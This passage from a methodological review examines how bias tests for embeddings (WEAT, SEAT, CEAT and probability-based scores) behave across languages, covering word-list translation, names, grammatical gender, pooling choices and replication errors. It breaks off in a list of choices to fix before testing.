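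WEATHub also began with machine translations that native-speaking annotators corrected. Mukherjee and colleagues then asked each annotator for gendered forms, alternative translations and five extra words per category that suited the language. The Greek annotator added "anemone" to the flowers, and the Danish annotator added "chamomile" and "rose hip". Most languages had at least two annotators, but some had only one. The team also wrote new tests on disability, sexuality, education, immigration and offensive language, choosing ten words per category with the annotators' help.

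In *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) replaced translated word lists with lists written by volunteers. For CA-WEAT ("cultural aware" WEAT), they asked volunteers to list 25 flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things. The words only had to be common in the volunteer's culture. The task is hard, and five of the 14 volunteers in the pilot study did not finish it.

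They argue against translation because of how psychologists chose the original words. American students had rated words for pleasantness or listed as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds, and the psychologists picked items that were familiar and unambiguous. A correct translation can lose both properties. In Spanish, "blade" becomes "hoja", which also means a sheet of paper and so has little to do with weapons. "Fiddle" and "violin" both become "violín", which shortens the list. The Dutch lists published with *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis, 2020) translate "equations" as "vergelijkingen", which also means "comparisons". Turkish "kız" can mean "girl" or "daughter", which are separate entries in the English list of female terms.

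| | XWEAT | WEATHub | CA-WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | Corrected translation | Corrected translation plus local words | Native speakers' own lists |
| Languages besides English | 6 | 24 | 25, of which the study analysed 8 |
| Tests | Six of the original ten | The same six, plus new social tests | Flowers/insects and instruments/weapons only |
| Lists per language | 1 | 1 | 1 to 24 |
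| Main weakness | Ambiguous, merged or foreign words | Extra words differ from language to language | No social tests |

### How much the result depends on the list

CA-WEAT keeps each volunteer's list separate, so researchers can measure how much the effect size varies from one reasonable list to another. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño analysed 82 sets of lists in nine languages: 24 each in German and Italian, 12 in Croatian, 10 in Spanish, 5 in English, and one or two each in Arabic, Catalan, Russian and Turkish. They also bootstrapped each test 5,000 times, resampling both the target and attribute words.

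Effect sizes varied widely within one language. In static vectors built from German Wikipedia, the German lists gave a median effect size of 1.1 for flowers and insects, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.4, while the translated German list gave 1.3. A researcher with only one list could have reported almost no association or a very strong one, even though few people would doubt that this association exists. For American English, in static vectors built from web text, three of the five volunteers' lists were compatible with no bias at the 95% level, while the original English list gave 1.3.

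Translated lists generally produced higher effect sizes than the volunteers' lists, though the differences were not significant. This may be because the psychologists could pick the clearest cases from a large pool, while each volunteer had to think of 25 words. The last few were probably less typical, and that extra variation lowers d.

Using only one list per language can also create a false pattern. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño asked whether d depends on how much more often the pleasant words occur in the training text than the unpleasant ones. This difference seemed to explain about half of the variation in d (R² = 0.49) when they used only the original English list and the eight translations, but almost none (R² = 0.001) when they added the 82 volunteer lists.

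They conclude that no single list can represent a language. Their evidence comes from the two non-social tests, so it doesn't show how much lists for gender or caste vary. But social categories have vaguer boundaries than flowers do, so there is little reason to expect their lists to be more stable. Several people should write lists independently, and the researcher should report d for each list as well as the average.

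### Human and machine translation

Mukherjee and colleagues compared human translations with Google Translate's output. They used the same gendered forms in both versions and left out the extra local words, so only the translation differed. In Korean, the human version gave a larger absolute effect size on all six tests. They saw the same tendency in other languages and advised against relying on machine translation alone.

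Human translation is a sensible precaution, but a larger effect size is not necessarily more accurate. A good translator may raise d by choosing clearer words, which reduces noise, but unconsciously choosing more stereotyped words would also raise it. Telling which had happened would require an independent measure, such as ratings by other native speakers.

The German result was the opposite. Mukherjee and colleagues found significant gender bias with Google's translations, but not with human translations that also used gendered forms and local words. Since they changed three things at once, we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered. The gendered forms are a plausible cause, because machine translation often gives only the masculine form of a word for a person.

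Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, adapted SEAT to Maltese, a Semitic language with heavy Romance influence. They machine-translated the sentences in the six SEAT files on gender and then, as native speakers, corrected the grammar and structure themselves. These files cover careers, mathematics and science, each in one version with names and one with group terms such as "son" and "daughter". Galea and Borg also translated a separate list of gendered word pairs for a debiasing experiment, but had to drop some pairs. "Gal" and "chick" both became "tfajla", and they found no Maltese equivalent for "brideprice".

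### Phrases and lists of unequal length

One English word often becomes several words in another language. Turkish for "brother" is "erkek kardeş", literally "male sibling", and Mukherjee and colleagues found many such phrases in Vietnamese and Thai. Static embeddings often have no entry for a phrase or a rare word. The static vectors that España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño used lacked 14 words from the Arabic translation of the flowers and insects test and 11 from the Turkish one. SEAT avoids this problem because a contextual model can process any phrase, but the researcher still has to decide how to combine the phrase's tokens, and should check that one list doesn't contain far more phrases than the other.

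Merged, missing and added words also leave the two target groups with different sizes. The original test statistic S then becomes misleading, because it compares sums. If X has ten words, Y has eight and every word scores 0.05, S is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 even though the groups are identical. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with means:

S′ = mean of s(w) over X − mean of s(w) over Y

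In this example, S′ is 0. The effect size d doesn't change, because it already uses means. The one-sided p-value doesn't change either, as long as each random regrouping keeps the original group sizes, because S and S′ both rise whenever the total score of X rises.

Adding local words changes the spread of d by chance. For groups of n and m words, the spread is √(1/n + 1/m), which equals the earlier formula when the groups are the same size. Adding five local words to each of two eight-word groups reduces the spread from 0.50 to 0.39, while adding them to only one group reduces it to 0.45. Local words make the test more precise as well as more relevant, provided they are as typical as the words already there.

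### Names

Besides gender, a name can suggest a person's age, religion, class or family background. If the men's and women's names differ in any of these, a test meant to measure gender will also pick up that difference.

Lauscher and Glavaš left the English names unchanged in the test of careers and family, because names such as Paul and Lisa were frequent enough in the other languages' vocabularies. The effect size in Turkish was 1.85. But a Paul in Turkish text is usually a foreigner, so this result may reflect how Turkish Wikipedia describes foreign men and women more than it reflects Turkish ideas of gender. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis kept the English names in their main Dutch test but also made a second list of popular Dutch names from the Dutch social insurance bank's data.

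Galea and Borg showed that a name's origin can substantially change a model's predictions. In a separate experiment, they gave BERTu, a masked model for Maltese, the sentence "[name] works as a ___". Its top five predictions included doctor and lawyer for "John", but carpenter, fisherman and cook for the Maltese equivalent, "Ġanni". Both are men's names, so gender cannot explain the difference. English names may suggest higher education or social status in Malta, but two names are too few to establish that.

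In India, a surname often reveals caste or religion. To measure religious bias, Mukherjee and colleagues tested Hindi surnames against adjectives in a multilingual model and found an effect size of 1.41 (p = 0.001). Full names would therefore be a poor choice for a Hindi test of gender unless the male and female lists used the same surnames.

Official records help match names by frequency, but the names may still differ in other ways. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, compiled 49 pairs of German men's and women's names from common baby names and phone book records. Names from baby name lists tend to belong to younger people than names from phone books. In the 2017 tests, some embeddings associated young people's names with pleasantness, so an age mismatch between the men's and women's names could look like gender bias. The safest approach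 is to match each man's name with a woman's name of similar frequency, generation, religion and origin, and then have native speakers check the pairs.

### When the sentence itself carries gender

In English, "This is Paul" and "This is Lisa" differ only in the name. Many languages have grammatical gender, which means that every noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine and the words around it must agree. Here are four simple sentences in Spanish:

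| English | Spanish | Words that show gender |
|---|---|---|
| This is Paul | Este es Pablo | Este |
| This is Lucy | Esta es Lucía | Esta |
| This is a salary | Este es un salario | Este, un |
| This is a wedding | Esta es una boda | Esta, una |

The sentence about Lucía now shares "Esta es" with the sentence about the wedding, and the sentence about Pablo shares "Este es" with the one about the salary. The model may place the sentences in each pair closer together for that reason alone.

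A small effect of this kind is enough to produce a large d. Suppose that two sentences with the same grammatical gender gain b in cosine similarity, and that the model has no stereotype at all. If a share p of the family nouns and a share q of the career nouns are feminine, the men's sentences score b(p − q) on average and the women's score −b(p − q). The difference in means is therefore:

D = 2b(p − q)

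Suppose b is 0.02 and feminine nouns make up six of the eight words in the family list and two of the eight in the career list. Then D is 0.02. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.01, d is 0.02 / √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 1.41, which looks like a strong gender stereotype even though grammar alone produced it.

According to the formula, the effect disappears when both lists have the same share of feminine nouns, and it can hide a stereotype as well as imitate one. The usual German translations of the eight mathematics words (Mathematik, Algebra, Geometrie, Analysis, Gleichung, Berechnung, Zahl and Addition) are all feminine. Among the arts words, Tanz (dance) and Roman (novel) are masculine and Drama is neuter. Grammatical gender should therefore move the mathematics words closer to the female terms and lower d. Lauscher and Glavaš found a non-significant 0.46 on this test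 in German and took the generally low German scores as a sign that German texts are less biased, but grammatical gender is another possible explanation.

There is good evidence that grammatical gender affects real embeddings. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, showed that nouns for inanimate things lie closer to nouns of the same grammatical gender than to others. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) used WEAT on static vectors to compare grammatical gender with ordinary gender stereotypes. One test measured the stereotypes, and the other used objects whose names have opposite genders in German and Spanish. For example, "moon" is masculine in German (der Mond) and feminine in Spanish (la luna), while "sun" is the reverse.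 If the moon is closer to male terms in German and to female terms in Spanish, its meaning is an unlikely cause. As the title states, the grammatical associations were stronger.

That design would make a useful second control for SEAT. A researcher could put grammatically masculine and feminine nouns for objects into the social test's templates and measure their association with male and female terms. If d is large for spoons and tables, a similar d for careers or sciences is not good evidence of a stereotype.

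### Writing around grammatical gender

The simplest remedy is a template that doesn't change with gender. In Spanish, "Hablamos de …" ("We are talking about …") works for names such as Pablo and Lucía, and for plural nouns that need no article, such as the words for salaries and weddings. This is easier in Dutch because "een" has only one form, so Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis could translate "This is a" as "Dit is een" throughout. But they had to avoid the pronoun "zij", which means both "she" and "they".

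Some sentences need to be rewritten rather than translated directly. Gamboa and colleagues describe a French example from another type of bias test. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" could become "Les femmes sont bavardes" and "Les hommes sont bavards", where the adjective changes with the noun. The French researchers instead used "parlent à tort et à travers" ("talk all over the place"), which is the same for women and men. Gnadt and colleagues dropped 13 templates when they adapted an English question-answering test to German because they could not avoid gendered wording.

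A noun that can refer to a person of any gender may still be grammatically masculine or feminine. In German, "die Person" (person) is feminine and "der Mensch" (human being) is masculine, and Gnadt and colleagues report that such words influence perceived gender. German speakers also often use the masculine form of a job title for people of any gender, so a masculine title may mean a man or anyone in that job. One way around this is to compare feminine titles for engineers and lawyers with feminine titles for nurses and teachers, then repeat the comparison with masculine titles. Every target in a comparison then has the same grammatical gender.

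In languages such as Maltese, the verb also changes with the subject's gender. "Ġanni works" is "Ġanni jaħdem", but "Ġovanna works" is "Ġovanna taħdem". A program that inserts names into a fixed template will therefore produce errors. Galea and Borg had this problem when they automatically swapped gendered words to create training text for debiasing. In a sample of 200 of the resulting sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors. If such errors occurred mostly in sentences about women, a SEAT effect could be due to bad grammar rather than a gender association.

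Languages without grammatical gender have the opposite difficulty. Finnish has a single pronoun, "hän", for "he" and "she", so "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become "Hän oli arka". Gamboa and colleagues found that researchers usually replaced such pronouns with names or with words like "man" and "woman". Where SEAT files use pronouns as gender terms, translators have to find substitutes or accept shorter lists.

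*EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in European languages, asks translators whether the grammar of a sentence must indicate a man or a woman, and tells them to ignore whether the content sounds stereotypically male or female. The same check would suit SEAT templates, and native speakers could answer the question for every finished sentence in a SEAT file.

### Removing the grammatical component

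If rewriting isn't possible, the researcher can try to remove grammatical gender from the vectors. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) did this for static Spanish embeddings. It estimated one direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns and another that separates male from female meanings. It then removed the part of the second direction that overlapped with the first.

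Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended the idea to contextual models, including mBERT (the multilingual version of BERT) and XLM-R. They collected nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine, and placed them in ten neutral templates. Their most successful method has three steps:

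1. Average the vectors of the masculine nouns, and separately those of the feminine nouns.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives the grammatical direction g.
3. For any word vector e, subtract the part that lies along g: e′ = e − (e · g)g.

They then measured how far apart masculine and feminine words remained on an axis from male to female meanings. Across six combinations of language and model, removing g closed 96% to 99% of the gap for nouns they had not used to estimate g. It preserved 76% to 92% of the gap for pairs of job titles such as "actor" and "actriz". Part of their paper describes measuring along g itself, but every word would score exactly zero on g after the removal, so the published figures must come from the male-to-female axis.

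Xiao and Li conclude that neutral templates give the cleanest estimate of g. Templates removed slightly more of the noun gap than Wikipedia sentences did in all six cases. But Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six, including both XLM-R cases, on the combined score that also rewards preserving the job-title gap. The choice seems to matter little for multilingual models.

More basically, the method removes some social gender along with grammatical gender, because the two nearly always go together in words about people. The 8% to 24% drop in the job-title gap may come from removing grammar, as intended, or from losing social meaning that should have been kept. The remaining gap may still contain grammar, because "actor" and "actriz" differ in both grammatical and social gender. Xiao and Li also tested only two closely related languages, used vectors of single words, and did not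 report SEAT effect sizes before and after the removal. A researcher who applies the method to SEAT should therefore report both values of d. If the effect disappears after the removal, grammar is a likely cause, but a real stereotype that lay along the removed direction would disappear too.

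## Getting vectors from a masked model

A masked model produces a vector for every token at every layer. To get a single vector for a sentence, the researcher has to decide which of these to use and how to combine them. Different decisions can give effect sizes with opposite signs for the same words.

### From one sentence to 91 vectors

Suppose the sentence is "This is Latisha." and the model is mBERT, which processes it in three steps:

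1. The tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Say it keeps "This" and "is" whole and splits the name into "Lat" and "isha". With the full stop and a special token at each end, the sentence has seven tokens.
2. Layer 0 looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token. At this point "isha" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from an adjustment for its position.
3. Each of the next twelve layers updates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "isha" also carries information about "Lat" and "This is".

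With one vector per token at each layer, seven tokens and 13 layers (counting layer 0) give 91 vectors. XLM-R works the same way, but its larger version has 25 layers, counting layer 0, and 1,024 numbers per vector.

Most researchers take the last layer or the one before it. They then reduce its seven vectors to one in one of three ways:

| Rule | Vectors used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Special first token | The one at the start of the sentence | May not summarise the sentence |
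| Average of all tokens | Everything, including "This" and "is" | Mixes the name with the template |
| The test word's own tokens | "Lat" and "isha" | Needs a further rule for combining the pieces |

BERT and mBERT are pretrained to predict whether one passage follows another from the vector of the special first token, which gives some reason to treat that vector as representing the whole text. XLM-R's pretraining omits this task, so its first-token vector was not trained to summarize the text. Using it as the sentence vector is therefore harder to justify in XLM-R than in mBERT.

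Averaging all the tokens gives more weight to names that the tokeniser splits into more pieces. If special tokens are excluded, the name makes up one of the four tokens in "This is Adam." (25%) but two of the five in "This is Latisha." (40%). A name split into four pieces would make up 57%. The scores within a group will then vary partly because of how the names were split, and that variation changes d.

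### Why it matters more in some languages

Taking a word's first piece, its last piece or the average of its pieces gives different vectors only if the tokeniser splits the word, so the choice matters more in languages where that happens often. mBERT has about 110,000 vocabulary entries for 104 languages, and XLM-R has about 250,000 for 100. Frequent strings get their own entries, so words in languages with less training text, and long words with many endings, are more likely to be split.

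The same pattern appears within English. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz compared the rules on BERT using template sentences. "White men/Black women" in the table is a test of white men's and Black women's names against traits stereotypical of each group.

| Test | Special first token | Average of the word's pieces | First piece | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
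| European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| White men/Black women, stereotyped traits | −0.53 | 1.49 | 1.36 | 0.09 |

All the words in the career test are in BERT's vocabulary, and the three rules for pieces agree to within 0.02. For the test in the last row, cutting the lists down to words in the vocabulary left nothing to test. The last piece gives almost no effect on that test, while the first piece gives a very large one. On a shorter version with the same names and fewer traits, the last piece gave 1.66. Husse and Spitz's conclusion that the choice of piece does not seem to matter is fair for most of their English tests, but their own figures contradict it for the names that BERT splits most.

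The last piece of a word can also be a grammatical ending. If a tokeniser splits the German "Ärztin" (female doctor) and "Lehrerin" (female teacher) before the final "in", the last-piece rule represents both jobs by the same suffix. Their vectors would then be similar because both words are feminine, regardless of what the model associates with doctors and teachers. The first piece, on the other hand, may be a prefix that unrelated words share.

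When Mukherjee and colleagues tested disability-related and insulting words against male and female terms in Chinese, they found a significant negative effect using the first piece of each word, but no significant effect using the average of the pieces. Averaging is the safer default because it uses the whole word. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on improving word embeddings, cites earlier work that found averaging best for words of several tokens. Summing the pieces, as España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño did, gives the same cosines as averaging because the sum and the average point in the same direction.

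### The sentence's vector or the word's vector

SEAT originally used one vector for the whole sentence. May and colleagues obtained it by the usual practice for each encoder: the vector of the special first token for BERT, that of the last token for GPT and GenSen, the average of the token vectors for ELMo and GloVe, and the largest value in each dimension across tokens for InferSent. They therefore compared pooling rules as well as encoders.

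For "This is Latisha." Tan and Celis would instead use the name's own vector from the last layer, after the model has read the rest of the sentence. They ran 92 tests, including 34 on gender and 31 on race, and the results for the smaller cased version of BERT show how much the change matters:

| Test | Word with no sentence | Sentence vector | Word's vector in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male/female names, career/family | −0.49 | −0.74 | 0.67 |
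| Science/arts, male/female terms | −0.23 | 0.11 | 1.02 |
| Male/female names, likable/unlikable | −1.37 | −0.66 | 0.64 |
| Male/female names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.69 | 0.68 | −0.44 |

Three of the four effects became clearly positive when the word's vector replaced the sentence vector, which fits the paper's argument that sentence vectors can hide bias. But the pleasantness effect moved the other way and was significant only with the sentence vector. In the larger BERT, the career effect was −0.57 for sentence vectors and −0.04 for word vectors, so the stereotype did not appear with either.

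Husse and Spitz also found fewer significant results and smaller effects with sentence vectors, and they recommend word vectors. Larger effects alone don't justify that choice. A better reason is that psychologists chose individual words to represent each concept in the original lists, and a word's vector contains less of the template. A sentence vector still makes sense when the meaning depends on the whole sentence, as in the tests about engineers.

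### Averaging a word over natural sentences

Templates show a word in only a few artificial settings. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, instead built one vector per word from many real sentences. A Stanford course handout illustrates the method with "kitten", which BERT splits into "kit" and "ten":

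1. Collect sentences that contain "kitten" from a large body of text.
2. Run each sentence through the model and combine the vectors for "kit" and "ten" into one.
3. Combine the results from all the sentences, for example by averaging them.

The researcher can then use the original WEAT formula, because each word has a single vector again. Bommasani and colleagues tested five models and found that using many contexts made the vectors considerably better on standard tests of word meaning. They also found "dramatic inconsistencies" between measures of social bias, so even the better vectors did not clearly show how biased a model was.

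A single vector discards most of what the model does with context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that one static vector explained less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors, on average, in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In the same study, static vectors made from the main direction of a word's contextual vectors in the lower layers still beat GloVe on many benchmarks. The loss is acceptable when testing how a model represents a name in general, but a single vector can miss a bias that appears only in certain settings, such as sentences about work.

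The other drawback is that every word needs its own sample of sentences, which may be hard to find for uncommon names in a small language. But when Husse and Spitz ran SEAT on Reddit comments, 100 sentences per word gave effect sizes similar to those from 1,000, so a modest corpus may be enough.

### CEAT: many effect sizes in place of one

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, also used natural sentences, but they averaged at a later stage. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) calculates thousands of effect sizes and combines them:

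1. For each name and attribute word, collect sentences from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014.
2. Pick one sentence at random for each word and take the word's vector from it.
3. Calculate d from these vectors in the usual way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, by default 10,000 times.
5. Combine the 10,000 values of d into a weighted average.

The weights come from a random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ. If dᵢ is the effect size in round i, the combined effect size (CES) is:

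CES = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + T)

Vᵢ is the variance within round i, and T is the variance between rounds. Suppose one round gives d = 1.0 with V = 0.10, another gives d = 0.2 with V = 0.30, and T = 0.10. The weights are 1/0.20 = 5 and 1/0.40 = 2.5, so the CES is (5 × 1.0 + 2.5 × 0.2) / 7.5 = 0.73. As T grows, the weights become more equal and the CES approaches the plain average, 0.6.

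CEAT's main advantage is that it shows the whole range of effect sizes. Two models can have the same CES even if d stays near 0.5 in every round for one and ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 for the other, and a single SEAT score can't distinguish them.

The p-value is much less useful. It depends on the CES divided by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows. If d varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 10,000 rounds give a standard error of 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. A negligible CES of 0.02 is then four standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.00006. But all 10,000 rounds use the same names and attribute words, so the small p-value shows only that the average for those words isn't exactly zero, not that the effect would hold for other names.

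Guo and Caliskan report that every combined effect was significant in every model, which is close to what we would expect from this arithmetic whether or not the biases are large. When Husse and Spitz repeated the tests, the only nonsignificant results were for gender in BLOOM, where the CES was 0.00. BERT's CES of 0.02 on the illness test was significant.

The size of the CES also means something different from the size of an ordinary d. Drawing one sentence per word adds random variation to each score, which makes the denominator of d larger. Let D be the gap between the groups, W the standard deviation between words in a group, and C the standard deviation that comes from context. Then, roughly:

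d = D / √(W² + C² + D²/4)

With D = 0.06, W = 0.03 and no variation from context (C = 0), d is 1.41. Raising C to 0.06 lowers d to 0.82, although the average association hasn't changed. Averaging each word's vectors first, as Bommasani and colleagues did, removes most of C and brings d back toward 1.41, so the two methods can give quite different values of d for the same model and sentences.

In one of their main findings, Guo and Caliskan ranked ELMo as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2, and observed that bias fell as models became more contextual. More contextual models have a larger C by definition, so the formula predicts lower scores for them even when the associations are equal. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 is less biased.

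Users of CEAT nevertheless tend to keep its defaults and labels. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) both used the figure of 10,000 and Reddit text. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022), like the original CEAT paper, calls a CES between 0.5 and 0.8 medium. This label suits a CES even less than an ordinary d, because a CES also depends on how much the vectors vary with context. For languages other than English, researchers would have to replace the Reddit comments with another source, which would have its own topics and prejudices.

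### Using the model's predictions

A masked model can also be tested on the task it learned, filling in a hidden word. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used this to build the log probability bias score, which needs no vectors or cosines. To test whether BERT associates programmers with men:

1. Give the model "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the gap.
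2. Hide the job as well, giving "___ is a ___", and record the probability of "he" in the first gap. This is the prior, which shows how much the model favours "he" anyway.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result from the result for "he".

Here is an example with made-up probabilities:

| Word | With "programmer" | With the job hidden | Log of the ratio |
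|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| she | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |

The score is 0.41 − (−0.69) = 1.10. Without correcting for the prior, it would be log(0.60/0.10) = 1.79, but 0.69 of that reflects the model's general tendency to predict "he", which is unrelated to programming.

To get an effect size, Kurita and colleagues calculated this score for every attribute word, subtracted the average for family words from the average for career words, and divided by the standard deviation across all the attribute words. Their permutation test shuffles the attribute words and keeps the targets fixed, which is the reverse of SEAT. They compared this score with ordinary cosines from BERT's last layer. An asterisk marks significance at the 0.01 level.

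| Test | Cosine | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European/African American, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male/female, career/family | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Mathematics/arts, male/female | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Science/arts, male/female | 0.88 | 0.96* |

Kurita and colleagues concluded that their score was more sensitive, but part of the difference comes from the length of the lists. On the race test, the cosine effect was larger but not significant, because only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. The spread of effect sizes expected by chance is 2/√10 = 0.63 for two groups of five names, but only 0.28 for two lists of 25 attribute words. The career test is a fairer comparison because each list has eight words under both methods, and the effect was more than twice as large with their score.

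The advantage did not hold up well in the replication by Husse and Spitz. Kurita and colleagues had replaced the target lists with a few common words, such as "flower" and "insect", arguing that many of the original words made the template sentences ungrammatical and so lowered the predicted probabilities. Husse and Spitz made the same simplification, used adjectives for the attributes, and got an effect size of 0.41 for flowers and insects, compared with 0.87 in the original. Keeping the original nouns gave 0.63, and using the full lists of flowers and insects gave 0.09. In natural sentences, some rare words had probabilities too small for the computer to represent, and the program returned no score.

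The method is also hard to apply to other languages. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a project on European languages, includes the score but only for masked models. Generative models need a different calculation, based on the probability of a continuation. Each gap holds one token, so a name that the tokeniser splits doesn't fit. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and in Spanish the noun can reveal the gender, as in "___ es programadora", which describes a woman. A high score in Spanish may therefore show only that the model has learned grammatical agreement.

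### Ten methods and one Tagalog test

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten ways of getting vectors for the word lists in WEATHub. Eight use either the first piece of a word or the average of its pieces, taken from layer 0, the second-to-last layer, the last layer, or the average of all layers. The ninth uses the special first token from the last layer, and the tenth uses FastText, a method for static embeddings.

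To choose between them, they devised a measure called sensitivity. It has three steps:

1. For each of the four word lists in a test, calculate the cosine distance between every pair of words in the list.
2. Take the variance of those distances.
3. Average the variances over the four lists, and then over the six tests.

Layer 0 scored highest, followed by FastText and then by the average of all layers, with subword pieces also averaged. They used that average for their main results because they wanted contextual vectors. The special first token usually scored very low, and they considered it unsuitable.

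They reasoned that a method with more varied distances would respond more to changes in the word lists. But distances can vary without meaning anything. If a program gave every word a random direction in a plane, the cosines would range from −1 to 1 with a variance of about 0.5. That method would be extremely sensitive but contain no information about the words. The measure also compares words only within a list, so it can't show whether flowers are closer to pleasant words than insects are. Unlike d, it depends on the scale of the cosines.

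In the Tagalog test of mathematics and the arts, a positive d means that mathematics words are closer to male terms than arts words are.

| Layer | Average of the word's pieces | First piece |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Second-to-last | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Last | −0.65 | −0.12 |
| Average of all layers | 0.16 | −0.24 |

The special first token gave 0.84 and FastText gave 0.80. With results ranging from −0.65 to 0.84, a researcher could report that the model links mathematics with men, with women or with neither. Even at layer 0, switching from the average to the first piece reverses the sign.

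Only the effect size of 0.84 (p = 0.03) was significant at the 0.05 level, and it came from the method that Mukherjee and colleagues thought least suitable. One significant result in ten attempts is unsurprising, so the most reasonable conclusion is that this test found no reliable association in Tagalog. Picking the most sensitive method would not change that, because a method's sensitivity is not evidence that the sign of its result is correct.

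España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño reached a similar conclusion when they compared layer 0 with a later layer in several models, using words without sentences. The differences were neither consistent nor significant. They also found that in many languages contextual models showed almost no association between flowers and pleasantness, and sometimes a reversed one. They suspect that building words from pieces damages their meaning. If a method fails on flowers and insects in a language, it can't support a claim about gender in that language.

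### What changed when the tests were rerun

Husse and Spitz investigated why published results disagreed so much. They reran four methods (SEAT with sentence vectors, SEAT with word vectors, CEAT and the log probability bias score) on eight English tests. The models were ELMo, BERT, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, though the log probability score worked only for BERT. They then varied one choice at a time: names or group terms, templates or Reddit comments, word or sentence vectors, and cosines or probabilities.

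They also found the coding error behind the strange ELMo results. ELMo's software takes a list of words, such as "This", "is", "Adam" and a full stop. The 2019 code passed it the sentence as a single string, which the software treated as a list of characters. ELMo therefore produced vectors for "T", "h", "i", "s" and so on, and the code combined those into a sentence vector. Tan and Celis built on the same code, so their code had the same error.

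| Test | Method | ELMo, original | ELMo, rerun | BERT, original | BERT, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | Sentence vector | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| | Word vector | 0.01 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| | CEAT | 1.35 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| European/African American names | Sentence vector | −0.38 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| | Word vector | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| | CEAT | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
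| Careers and gender | Sentence vector | −0.38 | 1.38 | −0.34 | 1.05 |
| | Word vector | −0.10 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| | CEAT | 1.31 | 1.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Correcting the error moved ELMo's career effect from −0.38 to 1.38, and the three methods now roughly agree on that test. CEAT used separate code, so its ELMo scores hardly changed. The correction also undermines the claim that newer encoders showed less bias in 2019, at least for ELMo.

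The coding error can't explain the changes in BERT's scores. On the careers test, the score changed greatly, from −0.34 to 1.05, though Husse and Spitz call the differences in BERT's sentence scores slight and attribute them to cleaner templates and variations in the model. Tan and Celis had reported −0.74 for the same test in the same version of BERT, also using the special first token. If small edits to the templates can cause such large changes, the sentence vector is too unstable to measure the association.

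Husse and Spitz conclude that results become more consistent once the errors are gone. This is true for ELMo, where scores from sentence and word vectors correlated at 0.84 across the eight tests. In BERT the correlation was −0.44, so tests that scored high under one method tended to score low under the other. Eight tests are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the two methods are clearly not interchangeable in BERT.

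Comparisons between papers can also mislead when the numbers measure different things. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño list three published effect sizes for flowers and insects in BERT: 0.22 from May and colleagues, 0.67 from Kurita and colleagues, and 0.64 from Guo and Caliskan. The 0.22 is for bare words, and the sentence version gave 0.62. The 0.67 is the cosine baseline that Kurita and colleagues wanted to improve on, and their own method gave 0.87. The 0.64 is a CEAT average. Replacing 0.22 with 0.62 brings the three results close together, but this may be a coincidence, because the studies used three different versions of BERT and their effect sizes aren't on the same scale.

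### What to fix before seeing the scores

Three layers, four rules for choosing the vector and two kinds of sentences already give 24 versions of a test. If the model has no association at all, about one of the 24 will be significant at the 0.05 level on average. A researcher should therefore write down these choices in advance:

- **The exact model.** This includes its size and whether it distinguishes capital letters. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño describe layer 11 of XLM-R as the next-to-last, but they also report 1,024 numbers per vector, which matches the version with 24 layers.
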